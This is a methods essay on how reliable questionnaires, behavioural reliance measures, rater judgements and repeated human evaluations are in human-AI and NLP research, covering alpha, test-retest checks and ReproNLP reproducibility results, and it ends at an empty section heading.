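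The average correlation between items was 0.55, so the high alpha is not due only to the number of items. Removing any item would have lowered alpha. Still, all eight statements begin with "I trust my primary LLM will", and people answered them in one sitting on the same scale. Some users may have given the same general opinion of their chatbot eight times, which would also produce a high alpha.

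Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item scale for how well users feel they can predict what a system will do. In the first study, 200 people saw examples from one of five versions of a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes. The versions differed in predictability. Alpha and omega were both 0.961, and the average item correlation was 0.804. In a second study, 200 people used a program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Alpha fell to 0.874, so the share of variance due to error more than tripled, from 0.039 to 0.126.

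Part of the fall may come from how Schuff and colleagues chose the items. They used the same answers to cut the scale from twelve items to six and to calculate the 0.961, and items that do well in one sample partly do so by luck. The five versions probably matter more, because the researchers built them to make people's answers differ, and reliability rises when true scores are more spread out. The 0.874 is therefore a better guide for a team studying one ordinary system.

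An alpha of 0.961 is also not clearly better than 0.90, because near-duplicate items raise alpha without covering more of the construct. One of the six statements is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and another is almost the same, adding only that the user knows this from earlier responses.

In the second study, Schuff and colleagues computed coefficients for three other questionnaires. SIPA measures how well informed users feel about how a system works, FOST measures trust, and NCS-6 measures how much people enjoy thinking hard.

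| Questionnaire | Cronbach's alpha | Omega total | Hierarchical omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived predictability | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.713 |
| SIPA | 0.852 | 0.886 | 0.593 |
| FOST | 0.780 | 0.830 | 0.100 |
| NCS-6 | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.392 |

Schuff and colleagues describe all four as adequately reliable because every alpha exceeds 0.75. But FOST has a hierarchical omega of 0.100, meaning that a general factor accounts for only about 10 percent of the variance in total scores. Hierarchical omega can be unstable for short questionnaires, so this estimate may be too low. If it is roughly right, FOST's total trust score mostly combines separate things, which makes it hard to interpret the finding that more trusting users predicted the system less accurately.

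### The 0.70 convention

Researchers commonly accept an alpha of 0.70 or higher. Cortina complained in 1993 that they reported such values without further comment, whatever the number of items. He argued that the required reliability depends on the decision being made. The SAT, an American university entrance test, can easily distinguish a score of 750 from one of 450, but not 750 from 749. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.70, the typical error in one user's score is the square root of 0.30, or 0.55 points. That precision may be enough for comparing large groups, but it is poor for identifying individual users who trust the assistant too much.

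A fixed pass mark also gives researchers a reason to reach it. In *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*, Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) collected alpha values from three sources: more than 30,000 from journals of the American Psychological Association, more than 89,000 from research on work and organisations, and more than 67,000 from a database of psychological measures. All three sources had more values at 0.70 than legitimate measurement practices could explain.

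Hussey and colleagues discuss two possible causes. Researchers may adjust a questionnaire until it meets the threshold, for example by dropping items that lower alpha in their own sample, or studies with lower values may go unpublished. Either would make published coefficients too high. The data come from psychology and do not establish that the same happens in research on AI systems, but teams there use the same threshold and can drop items just as easily. A team can reduce the problem by deciding before data collection which items to add up, or by calculating alpha again in a new sample, as Schuff and colleagues did.

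### Two items, or one

A scale with two items can be split only one way, and its standardised alpha equals the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the items. Schuff and colleagues used this formula for three two-item subscales of their predictability questionnaire. The values ranged from 0.881 to 0.908 in the first study and from 0.698 to 0.726 in the second. The lowest value is 0.002 below 0.70, so a strict application of the 0.70 rule would reject that subscale.

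A two-item scale can have a low alpha because its items cover different parts of a broad trait. Yankouskaya and colleagues also gave their participants a ten-item personality test with two items for each of five traits. Alpha was 0.70 for neuroticism but only 0.41 for agreeableness, which implies a correlation of 0.26 between the two agreeableness items. One is about being generally trusting and the other is about tending to find fault with others, so people can reasonably answer them differently. Two paraphrases of "I am trusting" would have a higher alpha but would measure agreeableness more narrowly.

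Internal consistency can't be calculated for a single question, because there is no second answer to correlate it with and the formula for alpha divides by k − 1, which is zero. The question may still be reliable, but researchers need other evidence, such as answers from a second session or a comparison with a longer questionnaire. Yankouskaya and colleagues measured self-esteem with one question and cited earlier findings that it correlates at 0.75 to 0.80 with an established longer scale. A team that writes its own question about trust usually has no such evidence.

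### Internal consistency beside rater agreement

When many people answer a questionnaire about the same outputs, researchers can calculate both internal consistency and agreement. In *CWF*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2026) calculated both for a system that writes popular science for children, teenagers and adults. Ninety readers each judged articles from six systems by answering 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 5, producing 540 completed questionnaires. The team reports Cronbach's alpha for consistency between questions and Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between readers, and states that Cronbach's alpha does not measure agreement.

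| Score | Questions | Cronbach's alpha | Average item correlation it implies | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | 12 | 0.908 | 0.45 | 0.781 |
| Fit to the reader | 16 | 0.939 | 0.49 | 0.803 |
| Reader's attitude | 12 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 0.793 |
| Overall | 40 | 0.948 | 0.31 | 0.812 |

The implied correlations come from the standardised formula, on the assumption that the team calculated Cronbach's alpha over all the questions in each score. The overall score has the highest alpha because it has the most questions, even though those questions have the weakest correlations with each other.

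The figures for agreement are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The spread of readers' scores that Fu and colleagues report within each combination of system, reader group and subject area implies a variance of about 0.6. But the average scores for the 18 combinations of system and reader group lie between 3.25 and 3.99, and their variance is only about 0.06. If those were the only real differences, Krippendorff's alpha would be near 0.1. For it to reach 0.81, average scores would have to differ by well over a point between the three subject areas, which seems unlikely on a scale of 0 to 5. A high Cronbach's alpha does not help resolve this discrepancy.

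### Halving the trials of a behavioural task

Split-half reliability works for any score with many parts, but the result depends on what the team splits. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) divided its participants into random halves 10,000 times and compared the halves' average judgements of the same scenes. This tests whether the differences between scenes would recur with other people.

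*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) also split its survey respondents into halves, to find out how well any prediction of their answers could do. For differences by political ideology, the two halves correlated at only 0.35, which the Spearman-Brown formula raises to 0.52 for the full sample. Even a perfect prediction can be expected to correlate with the full sample at no more than 0.72, the square root of 0.52. One language model's predictions correlated with half the respondents at 0.47, higher than the 0.35 between the two halves. This is possible because a prediction, unlike a sample of people, contains no sampling noise.

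To find out whether some users rely on AI advice more than others, a team has to split the trials in half. It calculates each user's acceptance rate in the odd and even trials, correlates the two rates across users and applies the Spearman-Brown correction. Each half should contain the same mix of correct and incorrect advice, because otherwise the halves may measure different things.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) has a suitable design, in which each participant made 50 predictions with AI advice. One of its scores counts how often participants kept their correct answer when the AI was wrong. If the AI is wrong in ten trials and a participant's first answer is right in half of them, that participant's score uses five trials. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise counts acceptance only when the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. It calculates separate rates for correct and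 incorrect advice, then averages them over participants.

These restrictions are sensible. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, simple rates of agreeing or switching do not capture whether following the advice was appropriate. But fewer trials mean more noise in each person's score. Suppose users accept advice 70 percent of the time on average, and the trials are independent and equally persuasive. A user with a steady tendency of exactly 70 percent will still typically be about three acceptances above or below 35 in 50 trials. The expected reliability depends on the number of trials and on how much users truly differ:

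| Trials behind each score | True rates differ by 5 points (standard deviation) | True rates differ by 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

A strong average effect can therefore go with poor measurement of individuals. Suppose explanations raise average acceptance from 40 to 70 percent, and users respond so similarly that their true rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points. With forty users and 50 trials each, the standard error of the average is about 1.3 points, so the effect is clear. But the reliability of individual scores is only 0.38, so a ranking of users by reliance would mostly reflect chance. Because users respond so similarly, the average is more precise, but there is little difference between individuals to measure.

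A team that only compares the two versions can accept this, but a team that wants to identify over-reliant users, or to test whether people with high trust scores accept more advice, needs more trials or a task on which people differ more. Even a split-half reliability of 0.86 would apply only to that session, because tiredness or hurry affects odd and even trials alike.

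## Test-retest reliability and raters who judge twice

The team behind the writing assistant has to ask the same forty users the same ten questions again to find out how much a trust score depends on the day it was measured. Test-retest reliability is how closely the two sets of scores match. None of the 39 papers in the SPHERE review checked it.

A correlation between the two sets shows only whether users keep their places relative to one another. Suppose trust scores on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 in each of two weeks and correlate at 0.80 between them. If everyone's second score were one point lower, the correlation would still be 0.80. The absolute-agreement version of the ICC treats that drop as error. Of the variance of 1.44 within each week, 1.15 comes from differences between users and 0.29 from error, and the one-point gap between sessions adds 0.50 to the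 total variance. The ICC is therefore 1.15 / (1.15 + 0.50 + 0.29) = 0.59.

Scores may have fallen because the questionnaire works differently the second time or because users really trust the assistant less, and the lower figure doesn't show which. Reporting the average change with a confidence interval helps. *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Dutch Version*, on a questionnaire for people with hip and groin problems, treats an interval that excludes zero as a sign of systematic bias. That is reasonable for patients whose condition is stable, but less so for people in their second week with a new tool.

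### How far one person's score must move

The standard error of measurement is the typical error in one person's score:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

For the trust scale, the standard error of measurement is 1.2 × √0.20 = 0.54 points. A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change is 0.54 × √2 = 0.76. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the smallest detectable change, about 1.5 points. A user whose score falls from 5.5 to 4.2 may not have lost any trust. Even if nobody's trust changes, about two of the forty users will show a change of more than 1.5 points by chance.

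For the group average, the team divides the threshold by the square root of the number of users, which gives 0.24 points. A half-point fall in average trust would exceed this, although the team could not tell which users it came from. The calculation is valid only if the users' errors are unrelated. An outage on the morning of the second session would lower many scores together, and adding users would not remove its effect.

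The reliability in the formula has to come from a retest. Using a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 instead would give a threshold of only 1.05 points, which is too low because alpha counts the effect of a bad day as part of the true score. A team that has both sets of scores can also calculate the threshold without a reliability coefficient, by multiplying the standard deviation of people's changes by 1.96. *Validity, reliability, responsiveness and interpretability of the EFAS-DK PROM* does this for a questionnaire for foot and ankle patients.

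### Choosing the interval

If the second session comes too soon, people remember their answers and repeat them, which makes the measure look more reliable than it is. Their opinions may have changed if the gap is too long, which makes the measure look less reliable than it is.

Schrepp and Thomaschewski (2024), in *Response Instability in User Experience Questionnaires*, tried to avoid both problems. They asked 67 students to rate products they already used, such as Netflix and Microsoft Teams, and to rate them again an average of 15 days later. They didn't say beforehand that the second survey would cover the same products, so the students had no reason to note down their answers. They also asked whether anything had fundamentally changed the students' opinion since the first survey, and dropped the 8 of 140 repeat ratings where something had.

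| Questionnaire | What it measures | Correlation between sessions | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMUX (4 items) | Usability | 0.76 | 58% |
| VISAWI-S (4 items) | Visual appeal | 0.73 | 43% |
| UEQ-S (8 items) | User experience | 0.80 | 40% |
| Net Promoter Score (1 item) | Willingness to recommend | 0.78 | 41% |

These correlations combine data from six products. Any differences in quality between the products raise the correlations, so a study of a single assistant would probably find lower ones.

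None of the average scores changed significantly between the sessions. Schrepp and Thomaschewski conclude that classical reliability is the wrong standard for such questionnaires, because practitioners only interpret averages. This is fair for a large survey of one product but less convincing for research on AI, where a team may want to know whether the people who trust an assistant most also accept more of its bad advice. Schrepp and Thomaschewski do warn against using repeated surveys to track one person's opinion, and their data support this. Changes on the VISAWI-S had a standard deviation of 0.82, so one person's score would have to move by 1.6 points on a seven-point scale to be distinguishable from ordinary variation between sessions.

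However, they overstate how much of the variation between people is noise, because they compare the spread of changes directly with the spread of ratings. For single UMUX items, the two are nearly equal, at 0.83 and roughly 0.9. But each change includes the errors from two ratings, so the noise in one rating has a spread of 0.83 / √2 = 0.59, which accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in ratings.

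### When the assistant or the user changes

Schrepp and Thomaschewski could choose products that people had used for years. Someone who has just started using an AI assistant is still learning what it does well, and every good or bad suggestion may change how much they trust it. The company behind the model may also update it between sessions without notice, a risk that *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out. A low retest correlation could therefore mean either that the questionnaire is noisy or that trust really changed.

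Most of the literature can't separate the two. According to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), 88 of the 128 most cited articles on the subject measured trust only once.

One solution is to show people the same saved outputs or recordings in both sessions. This would suit Scharowski and Brühlmann's study well, since its 1,485 participants only observed the AI interactions they rated. But people's trust in a system they have seen in a recording may differ from the trust they build by working with it.

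Freezing the model version is closer to real use, but it removes only one source of change. A frozen model can still give different answers to the same request, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and its users still learn.

A comparison group can show how much people really change. The team randomly assigns half the users to work with the assistant between sessions and the other half to do without it. Suppose the changes in trust have a standard deviation of 0.76 points in the group without the assistant and 1.10 in the group with it. Because variances add, real changes account for 1.10² − 0.76² = 0.63 of the second group's total variance of 1.21, which is a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The larger spread would be visible even if gains and losses in trust cancelled out and the average stayed the same.

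A third session is another option. Error lowers all the correlations between sessions by the same factor, while real change builds up over time and lowers the correlation between the first and last sessions most. If change accumulates step by step and reliability stays constant, then

reliability = (correlation of sessions 1 and 2 × correlation of sessions 2 and 3) / correlation of sessions 1 and 3

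If neighbouring sessions correlate at 0.72 and the first and third at 0.65, the estimated reliability is 0.80, which is higher than the correlation between any two sessions. With forty users, this estimate would be very rough.

### Missing figures for well-known questionnaires

Retest figures are hard to find for the questionnaires that human-AI studies use most. The Dutch research register Onderzoek met Mensen lists a study designed to measure the test-retest reliability of the System Usability Scale (SUS) in rehabilitation care. The abstract of *Translation and validation of the System Usability Scale to a Dutch version* (2022) describes the Dutch scale as reliable but gives no coefficient.

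Internal consistency figures are easier to obtain than test-retest figures. *Experienced mental workload, perception of usability, their interaction and impact* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 for the SUS and 0.65 for the NASA Task Load Index. Neither figure is evidence that scores would repeat a week later. The Task Load Index is also awkward to retest because it measures the workload of a particular task. People have to do the task again, and it may be easier the second time.

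*Human and AI Trust* includes a retest of a trust measure. But for the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, the most widely used in the field, a retest figure is as hard to find as one for the SUS.

When HCI researchers do run a retest, the sample may be too small to estimate reliability precisely. *The Development and Validation of the Technology-Supported Reflection Inventory* (2021) presents a questionnaire about how well technology such as fitness trackers helps people reflect. In the retest, 20 people answered it again after 14 days. The ICC was 0.73, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.88. On a trust scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, an ICC in that range would put the smallest detectable change between 1.2 and 2.5 points.

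### Raters who judge the same texts again

Raters, like users, may respond differently when they judge the same item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of NLP papers in September 2022 for reports of intra-rater agreement. Of more than 80,000 papers, 56 qualified, or about 0.07 percent. As the team acknowledges, that percentage exaggerates the neglect because many of the papers involve no human judgements. But 56 is a tiny number for a field that depends so heavily on labelled text, and more than half of those papers were about machine translation.

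Many of the 56 checks were also weak. Fifteen papers gave too little information to work out the interval between judgements, and most of the others had raters repeat their judgements within the same session, when they could easily remember them. Two earlier teams had found that raters became less consistent as the interval grew. One compared intervals of one week, two weeks and a month, and the other compared intervals from minutes to days.

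Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with two rounds of labelling two weeks apart. Crowdworkers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks: whether a text is offensive, whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an expression refers to anything. Thirty people started and 16 finished both rounds.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with own earlier label |
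|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Inference between sentences | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Reference | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The raters changed about a quarter of their labels. Individual consistency ranged from 67.5 to 81.5 percent, so a few careless people can't explain the result. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.23 within raters and 0.04 between them.

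The two columns also help answer the earlier question of when disagreement is informative. Raters disagreed with one another 33.3 percent of the time and with themselves 25.8 percent of the time. If a rater's two answers to a text are independent draws from that person's own tendencies, only the 7.5-point gap comes from lasting differences between raters. The other 25.8 points, more than three-quarters of the disagreement, would have arisen even if all raters had the same tendencies, which is a problem for anyone who treats each label as a person's settled perspective.

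These proportions don't represent NLP data in general, because the team deliberately chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. A changed label is also not always a mistake. If a text supports two readings, a careful rater may see one the first time and the other a month later.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use agreement between raters, together with each rater's agreement with their own earlier labels, to tell why raters disagree about a text. They reasoned that when raters disagree with one another, the text is probably subjective if they stick to their own labels and probably ambiguous or difficult if they change them. To test this, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications didn't predict either kind of agreement. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, so the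 test was unlikely to confirm the idea even if it is right.

Consistency may also vary between parts of a single judgement. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the plot, three times over periods of up to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them does not explain the lower agreement. The study is only an illustration because it had one reader.

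### Error or learning

Raters may change their labels because they have improved at the task. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, studied this with 25 people: psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in 30 AI-generated dialogues. They then labelled about 175 others over two weeks and relabelled the first 30 from scratch.

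The raters' agreement with their own earlier labels was low, with a mean Krippendorff's alpha of 0.442. It was higher for the psychologists and communication experts (0.514) than for the other raters (0.394). On average, raters kept 65 percent of their labels for a technique.

Some of the changes were consistently in one direction, which random error would not produce. Raters used the vague label "Liking" 25 percent less often in the second round and the more specific "Labeling" 46 percent more often. The experts also described more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.28 to 3.27 per text, while the other raters described about as many as before. Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign of growing competence.

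Other results fit that explanation less well. If raters were all learning to recognise the same techniques, they should have agreed with each other more, but agreement barely rose, from 0.319 to 0.327. They reported feeling more competent and confident, as people usually do after weeks of practice. The team also held a question-and-answer session after the first round, so clearer instructions may explain some of the change.

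The team's other evidence is that language models did slightly better when given the second-round labels as examples. With 30 examples, the overlap between a model's labels and the raters' labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536. But the models were tested against labels that the same raters had given to the other dialogues after the question-and-answer session. The second-round labels may have helped because they reflected the raters' later habits, whether or not those habits were correct.

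So the raters probably learned something, but nobody can say how much. A few dialogues with known answers would have shown whether the changes in their ratings were improvements. A third round would also have helped, because if the raters had finished learning by the second round, their third-round ratings should match the second round better than the second matched the first.

The same raters filled in the NASA Task Load Index after each round, and their average workload score rose from 50.80 to 60.56, even though they were working faster. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that learners become more aware of their mistakes. Tiredness after more than 200 dialogues seems at least as likely. Under either explanation, the raters' experience of the task had changed, so counting the rise as measurement error would be a mistake.

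### Choosing between two answers again

Developers often ask people which of two AI responses they prefer, and train models on the choices. They seldom ask the same person to judge the same pair twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten people compared pairs of ChatGPT-style responses to their own past questions, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, they judged the same saved pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

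When they judged again, the raters preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The figure was 74 percent for responses they had first called "much better" and 59 percent for "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so not all the changes were reversals. Because of these figures, the team tested its models only on the strong preferences. With 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, a gap of this size could easily be chance, though it makes sense that strong preferences are more stable.

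In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, then judged some pairs again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order. Reversing the order is useful because a rater influenced by whichever response comes first could otherwise look consistent. The raters' judgments were highly stable, perhaps because similarity is easier to judge than preference.

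*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests, more radically, that some choices are unstable because the person has no preference to report. In one dataset, a person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The team examined 44 such repeats but selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the sample can't show how common such large differences are.

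In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Some requests were worded differently but meant nearly the same thing, and 16.7 percent of the paired ratings for these differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Rewording can change the meaning slightly, so this is only an approximate retest. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, and that excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain at least part of the pattern.

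In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) proposes a check that needs only one session. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and the check measures how often this holds. If ties are allowed, random answers pass 13 times out of 27, so a kappa-style correction is possible. Without ties, random answers pass 6 times out of 8, which is too often for the check to be much use.

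The proposal is theoretical, and it would miss many errors. If a rater's real order is A, B, C, accidentally reversing either A and B or B and C produces another valid order. Only reversing A and C creates a contradiction. A rater whose standards change from one day to the next could also pass both times, so a team that wants to know whether preferences last still has to ask again later.

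## Repeating a whole evaluation with new participants

August and colleagues (2022) had two raters check AI-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. Another lab later repeated the evaluation with two new raters. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, give the percentage of definitions in which the raters found an error:

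| System | Original: both raters | Original: at least one | Repetition: both raters | Repetition: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 38 | 57 | 78 |
| GeDi | 33 | 52 | 51 | 78 |
| DExperts | 67 | 86 | 54 | 78 |

Within each study, the gap between "both" and "at least one" is the share of definitions on which the raters disagreed. They therefore agreed on about 80 percent of definitions in the original and 76 percent in the repetition, or roughly 0.60 and 0.47 after correcting for chance. Neither level of agreement suggests a problem, even though DExperts was by far the least accurate system in the original and the three systems were about equally bad in the repetition.

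Raters within one study usually have the same recruiter, instructions and interface, so inter-rater agreement cannot be used to detect the effects of those shared conditions. In a small panel, the result also depends heavily on which raters happen to be chosen. Suppose raters differ in how much they prefer assistant A to assistant B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With three raters, this variation alone gives the average preference a standard error of 0.5 / √3 = 0.29 points, however many outputs they score. If A is really 0.2 points better, B will still score higher in about one study in four. With thirty raters, B will score higher in about one in seventy.

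Low agreement among participants is not enough to predict whether a repeated evaluation will give the same result. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated an evaluation in which three people ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.26 in the original and 0.35 in the repetition, but the average ranking was the same. But when a different lab repeated the same evaluation, it reproduced only one of the three pairwise rankings.

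Unlike a test-retest check, repeating a whole evaluation with new participants changes the people as well as the day, and usually the lab too. This is a harder test of the conclusion, but if the result differs, nobody can tell which change was responsible. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) ran both kinds of check. It repeated an evaluation of fluency with new participants, then asked the same participants again at different times, and also tried a different definition of fluency. It concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that the task might be ambiguous.

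### How ReproHum chose its experiments

Most of these repetitions come from ReproHum, a UK-funded project that studies what makes human evaluations in NLP reproducible. Its partner labs in many countries present their results in ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks in which several teams work on the same problem.

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for experiments to repeat, which proved harder than expected. The team started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. They dropped papers without a new human evaluation, along with evaluations that would cost more than $2,000 in payments, ran over long periods or needed specialists such as doctors. That left 116 papers. They wrote to each paper's authors, and 39 percent replied. The team obtained enough information to go further for only 20 papers. Authors who had nothing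 to send most often said they had moved on, usually from a graduate position, and had not kept the files.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, estimate that other researchers could repeat 5 percent of human evaluations in NLP from public information, and about 20 percent with the authors' help. They confirmed the 5 percent figure on a random sample of 20 papers, but it represents only one paper in that sample, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to 25 percent. Even the top of that range supports the conclusion that most evaluations can't be repeated from public information. This is probably still true, since Mei and colleagues found many of the same details missing from recent papers.

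The ReproHum project chose six experiments to repeat, balanced by the number of raters, the difficulty of the task and the raters' training or expertise. While preparing to repeat them, the team found flaws in five of the six. Across the project, the problems included errors in scripts and researchers intervening by hand in live experiments. For each flaw, the team had to choose between repeating a mistake and changing the experiment it was trying to repeat. Small questions also repeatedly came up that the original researchers couldn't answer, such as whether raters had seen the outputs in random order.

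The project therefore switched to a larger set of experiments, standardised and corrected them where necessary, and assigned two labs to each. Each experiment covers one quality on one dataset. The labs follow the original design as closely as they can, and they may not contact the original authors or each other. In the 2023 round, the project still tried to match every detail of the originals. Since 2024, the labs have drafted a solution whenever a detail is unclear, and both labs use it once the project team approves it.

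Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, justify allowing minor differences in a repetition on the grounds that evaluations should be robust to them. That seems right, since a ranking that depends on a detail nobody wrote down is weak evidence about the systems. But the original researchers can always blame a failed repetition on whatever changed.

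### Measuring how close a repetition came

ReproNLP compares scores with a coefficient of variation, CV\*, which expresses their spread as a percentage of their mean:

CV\* = 100 × (1 + 1/4n) × s / m

Here n is the number of studies, m is the mean of their scores for one system, and s is the standard deviation, corrected for the small number of studies. The scale has to start at zero, so 1 is first subtracted from ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. In an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, one system scored 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in the repetition. Subtracting 1 gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28 and a corrected standard deviation of 0.76, so CV\* is 26. With only two studies, CV\* is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their mean.

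Belz and Thomson call CV\* values up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They derived these bands from the repetitions collected so far, so a "good" value is good by the standards of NLP but may not be good enough to support a particular conclusion. CV\* also exaggerates small differences when the mean is near zero, which may be why the two worst values in the series come from evaluations in which raters counted redundancies or factual errors.

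The other measures are unaffected by a general rise or fall in scores. Pearson's correlation shows whether the systems kept the same pattern of scores, and Spearman's shows whether they kept the same order. The simplest measure is the share of pairs of systems that stay in the same order. If the second ranking were random, all pairs would stay in the same order one time in 24 with four systems, one time in six with three, and half the time with two.

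### The 2025 results

Belz and colleagues report eight repetitions of six evaluations:

| Original study | What raters judged | Raters per study | Mean CV\* | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata | Which paraphrase is closer in meaning | 120 in each repetition | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both repetitions |
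| Yao and colleagues | Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif and colleagues | Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Gu and colleagues | Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1 and 0 of 1 |
| August and colleagues, both raters | Factual errors | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |
| August and colleagues, at least one rater | Factual errors | 2 | 39.46 | 0 of 3 |

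Hosking and Lapata's evaluation is the most convincing success, because two labs repeated it independently. On a scale from −100 to +100, the best system scored 58 in the original and 57 in both repetitions, while the worst scored −39 in the original and −46 and −45 in the repetitions. Two systems only six points apart kept their order both times. Arvan and Parde, in *ReproHum*, report strong agreement with the original. Steen and Markert (2025), in *ReproHum #0744-02*, also found it highly reproducible but warn that the task may be much easier than those in comparable studies.

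Reif and colleagues' evaluation reproduced poorly. Their systems rewrote sentences in a more positive tone, and raters scored from 0 to 100 how much of the meaning, apart from tone, was preserved. A system that only paraphrased the sentence came first in the original, with about 90 points, and last in the repetition, with about 46. Five of the nine lost pairs involve this system, and another was a tie in the original. Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0669-08*, ran the repetition with crowdworkers, whereas the original used professional raters who first practised on ten examples and could ask questions. The crowdworkers agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10).

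Onderková and colleagues suspect that the missing practice session mattered, because judging whether a sentence has kept its meaning is confusing when the goal was to change its tone. They also suggest that people may expect more of AI now than in 2021. Higher expectations could explain lower scores overall, but they hardly explain why one system lost 44 points and another only 13.

The two repetitions of Gu and colleagues' study contradict each other less than they appear to in the table. Raters chose between summaries from two systems, MemSum and NeuSum. *ReproHum #0729-04* (Junker, 2025) ranked the systems in the opposite order from the original study. Its four raters preferred MemSum in 45 to 53 percent of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17. In more than half the cases, the two summaries shared at least five of their seven sentences. The original study's 60 percent preference for MemSum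 was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). All three studies are consistent with the two systems being about equally good.

### Rankings, scores and design

Scores are clearly less repeatable than rankings. Every system in Yao and colleagues' study scored lower the second time, although the order stayed the same. A team that releases only systems averaging at least 4 would have approved the one that first scored 4.71, but rejected it after the repetition. The same happened in the 2024 round with August and colleagues' evaluation of fluency, where scores fell by up to 0.8 points on a four-point scale and both repetitions kept all three rankings. Comparing ratings from different papers is therefore risky, even when the scale and question are identical.

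Rankings mainly stay the same when the systems' scores are far apart. In an evaluation by Castro Ferreira and colleagues, the scores hardly changed on repetition (mean CV\* 3.44), but three of 15 pairs of systems switched order because most of the systems had nearly equal scores. Rankings were less stable in the earlier repetitions, from 2020 to 2022, that Belz and colleagues collected. No study kept all its rankings, although the rankings on three individual criteria stayed the same.

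Across 26 evaluations repeated from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues found that results were more reproducible, as shown by a lower CV\*, when there were more raters, fewer answer options and direct comparisons between systems. All but one of the evaluations known to have at least seven raters had a CV\* below 23. Seven of the nine evaluations in their table with a CV\* below 11 offered raters three options or fewer. Comparative judgements had an average CV\* of 16.35, compared with 23.06 for ratings of one output at a time.

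The evidence for using more raters fits the statistical expectation that small panels give less stable averages. The case for comparisons is weaker than it looks. With 11 comparative and 10 direct evaluations, the difference between the averages is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The scoring may also explain part of the difference. Bai and colleagues subtracted the share of times raters chose a system as worst from the share of times they chose it as best. The scores of all systems therefore add up to zero, and strict raters cannot lower every score as they can on a scale from 1 to 5. This is a good reason to rank systems by comparison, but it doesn't show that the raters were more consistent.

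### Language models as tie-breakers

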